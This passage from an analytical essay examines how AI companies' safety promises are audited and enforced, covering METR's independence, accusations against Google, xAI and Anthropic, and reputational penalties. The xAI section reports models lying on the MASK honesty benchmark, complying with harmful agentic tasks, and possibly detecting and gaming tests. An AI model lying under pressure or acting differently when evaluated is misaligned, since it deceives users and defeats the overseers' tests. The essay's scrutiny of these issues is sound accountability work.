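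METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, comes closer to checking a commitment. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A second opinion from someone who has seen the private data is especially valuable when the decision is this close.

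### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic does not pay METR. METR says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But its research uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less research.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, meets this standard less well because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, but the same was true of some of Gujarat's auditors. An auditor that wants to attract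 other AI companies has a further reason not to seem difficult.

Gyges argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules for accountants. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but those officials have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

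METR's own reports support part of this criticism. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, states that METR's work depends on good relationships with them and that this affected the pilot's design. One result was a "silent exit option", which let companies withdraw without the public knowing. If companies that expect bad findings use it, the ones that remain will tend to look better than the industry as a whole.

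METR's record since then suggests that it doesn't just tell companies what they want to hear. In May METR (2026) publicly criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic gave METR greater access afterwards. That is encouraging, but METR had agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

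The three Gujarat reforms give a clearer picture of how far each arrangement has come:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Does anyone recheck the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system in Gujarat | The factory | The factory | Seldom |
| Reformed system in Gujarat | Random assignment | A central fund | Yes, for a sample of readings |
| Accord auditors | The company | No central fund among the December terms | No such requirement in the December terms |
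| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No regular check announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No regular check announced |

METR's funding meets one of the three conditions. None of the AI arrangements meets the first, but the companies could meet it without a new law by letting someone else assign auditors to them.

### Objections to outside audits

Companies object that auditors will see trade secrets. An auditor who moves between rival developers could easily reveal a training method by accident. METR (2026) says it tries to prevent this by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it under a codename. Financial auditors and bank supervisors also handle confidential information. Deciding what the auditor can publish is a harder problem. Anthropic's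 redactions may all have been justified, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason for removing it.

One remedy would be to let a second auditor see the redacted evidence and report whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. This would provide the missing recheck without revealing anything more to competitors, though a few more people would have access to the evidence.

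Outside auditors may make a company easier to attack, since thieves could target the auditor instead. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. When evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, less of the company's sensitive data has to leave the building. But this also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company, which can see what they look at.

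A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix quickly. Placing six evaluators at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, and METR's website lists only 27 technical staff. The companies must hire someone within four weeks of the deadlines' publication. Large consulting firms could supply enough people, but they may lack the skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

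A company can also use the shortage of experts as an excuse. A careful auditor with access to the company's records can check whether it ran the promised tests on the dates it gave, even without expert knowledge of AI. The few experts available could then concentrate on the questions that need them.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The science of testing models is also immature. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, an auditor who confirmed the scores would learn little about the danger the models pose.

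This objection is strong against any audit meant to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against audits of specific promises. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's computing pledge from the company's usage records, without any advanced science. People might have argued about what counted as safety research, but the auditor could have reported the result under each reasonable definition. Similar checks would work for a promise to hire a certain number of security staff or to finish a test before release.

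### Who would write the standards?

If each company writes its own standards, the weakest are likely to be the cheapest to meet. Several proposals would have a body outside any single company write the standards instead.

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. The levels range from brief assessments with limited access to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. A shared scale would help readers interpret the word "audited", which could now describe either 11 weeks of work with internal data or an afternoon spent reading a system card.

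The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have gone further by letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers and giving certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have been a strong incentive to seek certification. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, they would have the same reason as Gujarat's factories to pick the most lenient, and the public would lose some of its right to sue in exchange for a weak certificate.

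The industry could also create a single body of its own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade their plants. They had a strong common interest because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. AI developers share some of that risk, but they compete more directly with one another, and Responsible Care shows how little an industry programme may achieve when its members assess themselves.

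A body of this kind could still solve the problem of who chooses and pays the auditors. Each signatory would contribute to a common fund in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and the body would assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms. It would also pay a second firm to repeat a sample of the audits. Companies could veto an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as a contract with a direct rival, but would have to publish their reasons.

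## What has happened when AI companies were accused of breaking promises?

The best-documented accusations against AI companies came in 2025 and 2026, when critics compared what Google, xAI and Anthropic had promised with what the companies published and released. These accusations did not depend on auditors or insiders.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it did not publish a system card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed this broke two pledges. At the White House, Google had promised "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". In Seoul, it had promised to "publicly report" on its models' capabilities and to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing them.

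TIME gives the chronology:

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 9 | Google explains that the model is an "experimental" release |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes an eight-page card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds 17 pages on specific evaluations and mentions "third-party external testers" without naming them |
| 29 August | 157 | 60 British parliamentarians accuse Google of violating its commitments |

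Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the company had already run safety tests on the model and would publish a model card when it launched the finished version. An experimental release was supposed to be limited and meant to collect feedback, but Google had by then given the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, parliamentarians objected that a company cannot escape its safety obligations by calling a publicly available model experimental.

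The late report is hard to call a breach, because neither pledge gave a deadline. Google did publish a report, and it could say that it had kept its word. PauseAI seems to have recognised this, because in its background notes to the letter it accused Google of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment to assess risks. Still, a safety report published a month after release is of no use to anyone who had to decide in March whether to rely on the model. Even a report published on the day of release can come too late if the main danger is how a company uses a model internally.

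The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but for months it did not, even when reporters asked. After the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI" (the British government's AI Security Institute), and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The company also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google later turned out to have given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. The spokesperson's first statement was accurate, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the institute had tested the model before release.

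This information is the clearest consequence of the campaign. The parliamentarians had also asked for a timetable for future reports and a common-sense definition of deployment, but the statement TIME quoted offered neither. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians, but signing it gave them no power to penalise Google. Peter Kyle, the British technology minister, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By the time Google released the model, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

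PauseAI's choice of target also shows that which company gets accused can depend on who is making the accusation. Its British director, Joseph Miller, said the group was worried about other companies too, but had focused on Google because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool that February, the same time as Google.

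### Google's changing answers about Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini mode for difficult scientific problems. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the mode rather than the update, so a comparison with the previous Deep Think would have been fairer. But it would be hard to call such a large difference immaterial.

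Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports benchmark results, such as a gold-medal performance on theory problems from the International Chemistry Olympiad, but The Midas Project had asked about new risk evaluations. Google's first answer was that its existing risk evaluations applied because, it said, Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Its second was that it had also run additional ones before launch.

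A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind it had debuted in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Google's first answer. Gallagher infers that people were probably using an unannounced model for those seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations.

Even if that is right, it does not prove a breach. The passage commits Google to carrying out evaluations, and Google says it carried some out. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is true. If it is, Google kept the promise but gave the watchdog a misleading first answer. If it isn't, Google broke the promise and made a false statement about it.

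The only traceable consequences are the second answer and a critical entry on the watchdog's site. Google did publish Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in the month it released the model, even though the release was only a preview. A year earlier, it had treated the label "experimental" as a reason to wait. This looks like an improvement, but Google may have had reasons other than the criticism, including new laws.

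### xAI's missed deadline

xAI signed the Seoul pledge, so it owed the public a safety framework by 10 February 2025. That month it published a draft, which Gallagher describes as consisting largely of placeholders. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, quotes a sentence in which xAI planned to release an updated version "within three months". The company published the full framework in August, about six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after its own.

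The charge that xAI broke its promise holds unless an unfinished draft counts as a framework. AI Lab Watch notes that xAI had never put the draft into effect, so it could hardly have been the rules the company had promised to follow. Neither watchdog records an explanation from xAI for the delay. The consequences were poor ratings from people who track AI companies' commitments and, eventually, the publication of the missing document.

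### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's August framework included an unusually precise rule that the company would deploy a model only while "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

The MASK benchmark checks whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question without the role or the pressure to attract visitors. If the model consistently gives one answer in neutral conditions and clearly contradicts it under pressure, MASK counts this as a lie. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model can have a lie rate below 50% without being honest most of the time. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%.

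About a week after publishing the rule, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Developers had been using the model before the announcement, in which xAI wrote that the company had "quietly released" it the previous week under the codename sonic.

xAI said in the card that it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general-purpose assistant, so it concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

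xAI did not mention the limit in the model card, although Gallagher summarises the company's argument as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI also undermined its own argument by acknowledging that it ran the test because the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model".

The accusation against xAI is sound because, as AI Lab Watch points out, its rule made no exception for particular uses or for less capable models. xAI's best defence is that it had described the framework as thresholds and procedures it "may utilize". But if that phrase excuses this release, it would excuse any release, regardless of the number in the rule.

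A broken rule does not necessarily mean a dangerous model. AI Lab Watch considers MASK almost irrelevant to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, partly because a model may detect a test and adjust its behaviour. But Gallagher argues that a coding model that acts on its own may pose more of this risk than a chatbot. xAI could have made its case openly by amending the rule before the release. Instead, almost immediately after setting the limit, the company released a model that exceeded it.

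Later models came closer to the limit. Microsoft's model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives two rates for Grok 4 Fast, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls this an honesty rate but describes it as just below the limit, so she probably meant dishonesty.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under xAI's limit? |
|---|---|---|
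| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

The rule may have led xAI to work harder on honesty, on the test itself, or both. The company could, for example, have added instructions that improve the score without changing much else. The scores of 47% and 49% resemble the pollution readings in Gujarat that clustered just below the legal limit, but two scores are far too few to establish a pattern. The result for Grok 4 Fast also exposes a gap in the rule, because xAI had not specified which mode counts.

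The same is true of another limit in the framework, an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". In the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI reported that the model answered none of the harmful requests in its own test set but 17% of those in AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that involve several steps. The model met the limit if "restricted queries" means the requests in xAI's test set, but its answer rate was more than three times the limit if the term means those in AgentHarm.

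xAI suffered little visible harm. The accusation came mostly from watchdogs and their readers. Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026, but that was almost a year later, and the index covers much more than this rule. Some of the press criticism at the time was also mistaken. On 29 August 2025 TIME wrote that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, although xAI had posted a card for it dated 20 August.

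### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic changed its promise before doing anything the old version clearly prohibited. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the version that applied until February 2026, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

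On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a set of plans for itself and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," Anthropic wrote of the recommendations. It did keep a promise to delay in two situations, both of which involve models capable of greatly accelerating research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
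- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

An outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken either promise. The company acknowledges that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The most important was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. The company had hoped in 2023 that governments would act by the time its models became dangerous enough to require a pause, but Anthropic (2026) concluded that governments had moved slowly and now prioritised competitiveness. It also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not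 possible" and would probably require government help.

The second reason was that Anthropic's own judgement was under pressure, because the company could have been forced to stop if it found that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

The third was that people work better towards clear and achievable goals. Karnofsky, who led the revision, compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had already met two of its new goals. One required it only to launch some ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than making them succeed.

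### What the critics objected to

Some of the harshest critics agreed that Anthropic should abandon the old policy. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He objected that the company had benefited from a promise it was not going to keep. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an online discussion of the original policy, one of them, Evan Hubinger, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the document. These assurances made it easier for people worried about AI to work for Anthropic or to stop criticising it.

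Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression of a firm commitment to pause, and "Anthropic is responsible for that". The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a sentence reserving the right to revise a promise outweighs years of assurances that the promise was firm.

Critics also dispute that competition made the change necessary, because the old policy already allowed for it. Williams and Freund show that this exception grew over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall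 risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can now cross a threshold before any competitor does.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise and using the exception when the time came. He decided against it because he expected nobody would be alarmed, and other companies would learn they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics think other companies have learned this from Anthropic anyway.

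Anthropic lost some trust over the revision and received unfavourable headlines. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote in one that the company "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused it and three rivals of "moving the goalposts", though Anthropic still came first in their index. In November 2026 the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic also cited the revision. Readers' comments led the company to clarify its text in April. The text now states explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause, but this does not commit it to pausing.

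### Is an open revision a violation?

Anthropic did not breach its pause commitment by revising it. It had reserved the right to make changes, its board approves them, and it published the new text with its reasons. Its critics have not shown that, before the revision, it had trained or released a model that the old commitment prohibited.

But a revision can still wrong the people who relied on the promise. A borrower who has promised to repay a loan by June cannot change the date to December just by announcing it in May, because the lender has to agree. Nobody sought the agreement of the employees who had joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment, or of the critics who had criticized the company less because of it. Their complaint is weaker if they knew that the company could revise the policy, and stronger if its staff had told them not to worry about a revision.

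It also matters how close a revision comes to the time when the promise would have been hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed, which was a trivial breach. It then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of security to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people that level had to protect against. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the change hardly affected the risk. It may have been right, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it.

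The February 2026 revision was much larger, but it came before Anthropic had declared any model to be over the relevant thresholds, so outsiders had some time to respond. Anthropic announced the revision on the day it took effect, without advance notice, which its policy allows.

### Can a revisable promise constrain a company?

If a company can revise a promise, it has a third option besides keeping it and breaking it. Let R be what the company loses by openly revising the promise instead of keeping it. It will then keep the promise only if both of these conditions hold:

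a(q_b − q_k)L ≥ G and R ≥ G.

In the earlier example, the company kept its promise because breaking it would bring a gain of $100 million but an extra expected loss of $110 million. If it could instead revise the promise at a cost of $30 million in lost trust, it would do so and come out $70 million ahead. Better watchdogs would not change this, because they raise the cost of breaking a promise but not of revising one. They might lead more companies to revise their promises instead of breaking them.

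A promise that a company can revise can still protect safeguards when keeping them is less of a burden than the embarrassment of dropping them. Anthropic's experience fits this quite well. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That took many teams a lot of work, but Anthropic could manage it. A pause of several years would have been a far greater sacrifice, and the company gave up that part of the promise.

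A company that wants others to believe a promise should make the promise hard to revise. It could announce changes six months in advance, exempt models already in training from them, or give an independent body a veto. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, about such changes, but does not need the trust's consent.

OpenAI instead wrote an exception into its promise. Under its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective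 than the other developer's.

This is fairer to people who rely on the promise, because they know in advance when it may lapse. It is also easier to check than Anthropic's new conditions, since a competitor's release is public. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without such a release, critics could call that a breach. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would gain from deciding they aren't.

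Clauses like this also link companies' promises. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, and a third company with a similar clause can then cite both to justify relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, but the least careful company, which may never have promised anything, still has some influence over everybody else's standards.

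### The record so far

| Accusation | Company's reply | Does the charge hold? | Traceable consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | It was an experimental release, and Google was meeting its commitments | Partly: the reports had no deadline, but Google long failed to explain governments' role in testing | Letter from parliamentarians; Google named three testers and disclosed when the British institute got access |
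| Google updated Deep Think without the new evaluations it had promised | Earlier evaluations applied, and Google had also run more | Unproven | A second, fuller answer |
| xAI missed the Seoul deadline | None recorded by the watchdogs | Yes, unless a draft counts | Bad marks from watchdogs; full framework six months late |
| xAI released a model that exceeded its limit on lying | The model was for coding, so the result was not a serious concern | Yes | Criticism from watchdogs; later models came closer to the limit |
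| Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause | Pausing alone would not make the world safer, and the policy was always open to revision | Not as a breach, but people had relied on the promise | Critical headlines, lost trust, small clarifications to the text |

As far as is known, no company has withdrawn or postponed a model because of these accusations. Critics mostly obtained information and changes in wording. Google and xAI defended themselves by reading their promises narrowly, and nobody had the authority to reject their interpretations.

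The reaction was also out of proportion to the strength of the charge. xAI's breach of its own numerical limit was the clearest of the five, yet it attracted far less attention than Google's late report or Anthropic's open revision of its commitments. One explanation is that companies lose more trust when people expected more of them. Anthropic had persuaded many people that it was unusually careful, whereas few expected much of xAI. If that is right, reputational sanctions fall most heavily on the companies that promise the most, which gives the others a reason to promise little. But three companies are too few to establish this, and other factors may have contributed. A MASK result is harder to explain in a headline than a missing report, and PauseAI chose Google partly because of where its laboratory is.

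These cases also cannot show how often companies break promises without being noticed, because somebody noticed every one of them. They also leave out companies that kept a promise for fear of embarrassment, such as by finishing a safety report on time, because nobody had reason to accuse them. Some penalties are hard to see too, such as a researcher quietly turning down a job offer. To estimate how well accusations work, researchers would need a list of all the promises that came due in a given period, including the ones that companies kept. Model releases would be a good place to start, because outsiders can record when each model and its system card appeared.

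## How large are reputational penalties, and who imposes them?

Economists have used share prices to estimate how much companies in other industries lose when their misconduct becomes public. The reputational penalty is what remains of that loss after subtracting fines, legal costs and the cost of repairs. For some kinds of misconduct it is several times the fine, and for others it is close to zero.

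### How an event study works

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. If investors learn of misconduct and expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, the price falls immediately, before customers or lenders act. An event study measures that fall.

The main difficulty is working out what the price would have done without the news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used the 260 trading days that ended two days before each announcement. From these they estimated two numbers for each company: α, its average daily return when the market is flat, and β, how strongly its shares follow the market. The abnormal return on any day is then

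actual return − (α + β × market return).

They added up the abnormal returns over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after, and subtracted the fines and compensation the company had to pay.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion admits that it misled its customers. Over three days its shares fall by 5.2% while the market falls by 1%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the market's decline accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the company's fall. The other 4%, or $2 billion, is the abnormal fall. Investors expect the company to pay $300 million in fines, $100 million in legal costs and $200 million for repairs. The remaining $1.4 billion is the reputational penalty.

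The method works only if the news is a surprise. If a newspaper had reported the misconduct a month earlier, part of the fall would have come before the three days began. If a single company's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, an abnormal fall of less than about 5% over three days could also easily be a coincidence, so researchers average the results of many cases.

### False accounts, pollution and mis-selling

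The largest measured penalties fell on companies that published false accounts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 such cases that US authorities brought between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

Part of that loss was unavoidable, because investors had relied on false figures. If investors valued a company at 1.5 times its assets, and it overstated those assets by $10 million, its market value was $15 million too high. It would lose that $15 million once the truth came out, even if everyone still trusted its managers. Karpoff and colleagues therefore subtracted this correction as well as the legal penalties. For the 384 companies with enough data, the total loss of $152.5 billion breaks down as follows:

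| Source of the loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Fines and settlements with investors | 8.8% |
| Correction of the inflated value | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% |

The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. It also tended to be larger at companies that relied more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. But the figure for lost reputation is what remains after the other subtractions, so it includes costs such as the time managers spent on the investigation. The figure may also be too low, because about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and the study could not count later losses.

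Reputational penalties for polluters were much smaller. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but the loss was only about as large as their legal penalties, leaving almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with a known fine in 148 of them, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the study. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data.

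These two studies differ in many ways besides the type of misconduct. Armour and colleagues could compare different victims within a single system, because British financial regulators at the time announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the offence and the fine at the same time. Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements made between January 2001 and January 2011 and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies and had no earlier leak or competing news.

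In 26 of these cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example through weak checks on money laundering or by trading to push a market price up or down.

| Average, as a share of market value | Customers or investors | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
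| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None detectable |

When the victims were customers or investors, the reputational penalty was about seven times what the company had to pay. The penalty was no larger when the misconduct had clearly raised profits, so investors do not seem to have been reacting mainly to the loss of a profitable practice.

Fourteen cases are too few to show that harming third parties carries no reputational penalty. The margin of error on that estimate is more than two percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a 1% penalty. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the reaction to third-party cases stayed close to zero when Armour and colleagues added back cases they had excluded. They also mention a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller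 reputational losses than earlier research, possibly because it included less serious cases.

### People punish companies that might cheat them

People punish a company when its misconduct makes them expect to be cheated themselves, which explains the results of all three studies. A saver who learns that a bank sold unsuitable pensions to other people has good reason to doubt the next product it offers. But if the bank instead failed to check for money laundering, the saver's own account is probably as safe as before. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a river can still make excellent paint.

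The British results suggest that people don't often treat a company's dishonesty towards one group as evidence of how it will treat everyone else, or at least that investors don't expect them to. But many of the companies studied had broken a rule without necessarily deceiving anyone. An AI company that falsely says it ran a safety test has lied to everyone who read the statement, including customers who rely on its other statements about reliability and privacy. Such a lie could bring a larger reputational penalty than openly admitting that it had skipped the test.

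AI pledges cover both kinds of harm, so the likely penalties differ:

| Promise | Who suffers most if the company breaks it | Likely reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Describe accurately what a model can and can't do | Customers | Large |
| Protect model weights from theft | The company, and anyone a thief uses the model against | Moderate |
| Test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons | Strangers | Small |
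| Label AI-generated election videos | Voters | Small |
| Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Potentially everyone | Small |

In the last row, a global catastrophe, customers have little more reason to punish the company than if all the victims were strangers. The catastrophe would harm them too, but one customer's departure barely changes the risk.

In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded from their results that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market won't. There may be no regulator to penalise a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, so much depends on whether any of the company's audiences will act on behalf of third parties.

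### Customers

Consumers have little reason to do so, though they may well leave a company that mishandles their private conversations or gives their children dangerous advice.

Businesses have more bargaining power than individual consumers, because a large customer can demand an explanation or write a safety requirement into its contract. But a business that has built its product on an AI model could suffer badly if the developer paused, so Anthropic removed a risk to these customers when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

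Anthropic's sales did not collapse after that. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's initial public offering. By the end of September, over 11,900 businesses were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year.

This growth suggests that any sales lost because of the revision were small compared with the benefit of selling better models. Some customers may still have objected, since a loss of 2% of potential sales would be invisible in a business growing so fast.

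Customers who care about safety also have few alternatives to Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. A boycott makes more sense when a competitor has kept the promise that the boycotted company broke.

### Investors

No one could have done an event study of Anthropic's February revision, because the company's shares were not yet publicly traded. They began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

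Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but raised the price to $83 after investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. The revised safety framework had been public for almost nine months by then, so buyers who cared about it had time to learn about it.

Investors may even have welcomed the revision. A promise to stop development under certain conditions lowers a company's expected profits, so dropping it can raise the company's value. Suppose investors expected the change to add $20 billion in future profits and cost $5 billion in lost trust. The company's value would rise by $15 billion, and an event study would show no penalty despite the lost trust.

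McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect going public to put further pressure on Anthropic's commitments and test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success. Public trading makes future penalties easier to look for, but only very large ones would stand out. If Anthropic's shares move by 1.5% on a typical day, a researcher could easily mistake a $70 billion penalty for random variation.

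### Staff and recruits

Employees are more likely than customers to punish a broken safety promise. Some joined the company because of the promise and perhaps turned down other jobs, so the company has misled them personally, even if a disaster would mostly hurt strangers.

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to Fortune (2026), Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

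Coxon was objecting to the race as a whole, so the resignation is good evidence that safety concerns can drive staff away, but weak evidence that staff leave over a particular breach. It may also have had more effect on public debate than on Anthropic's research. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after it, though they note that the heads of leading AI companies added to the surge by calling for a slowdown.

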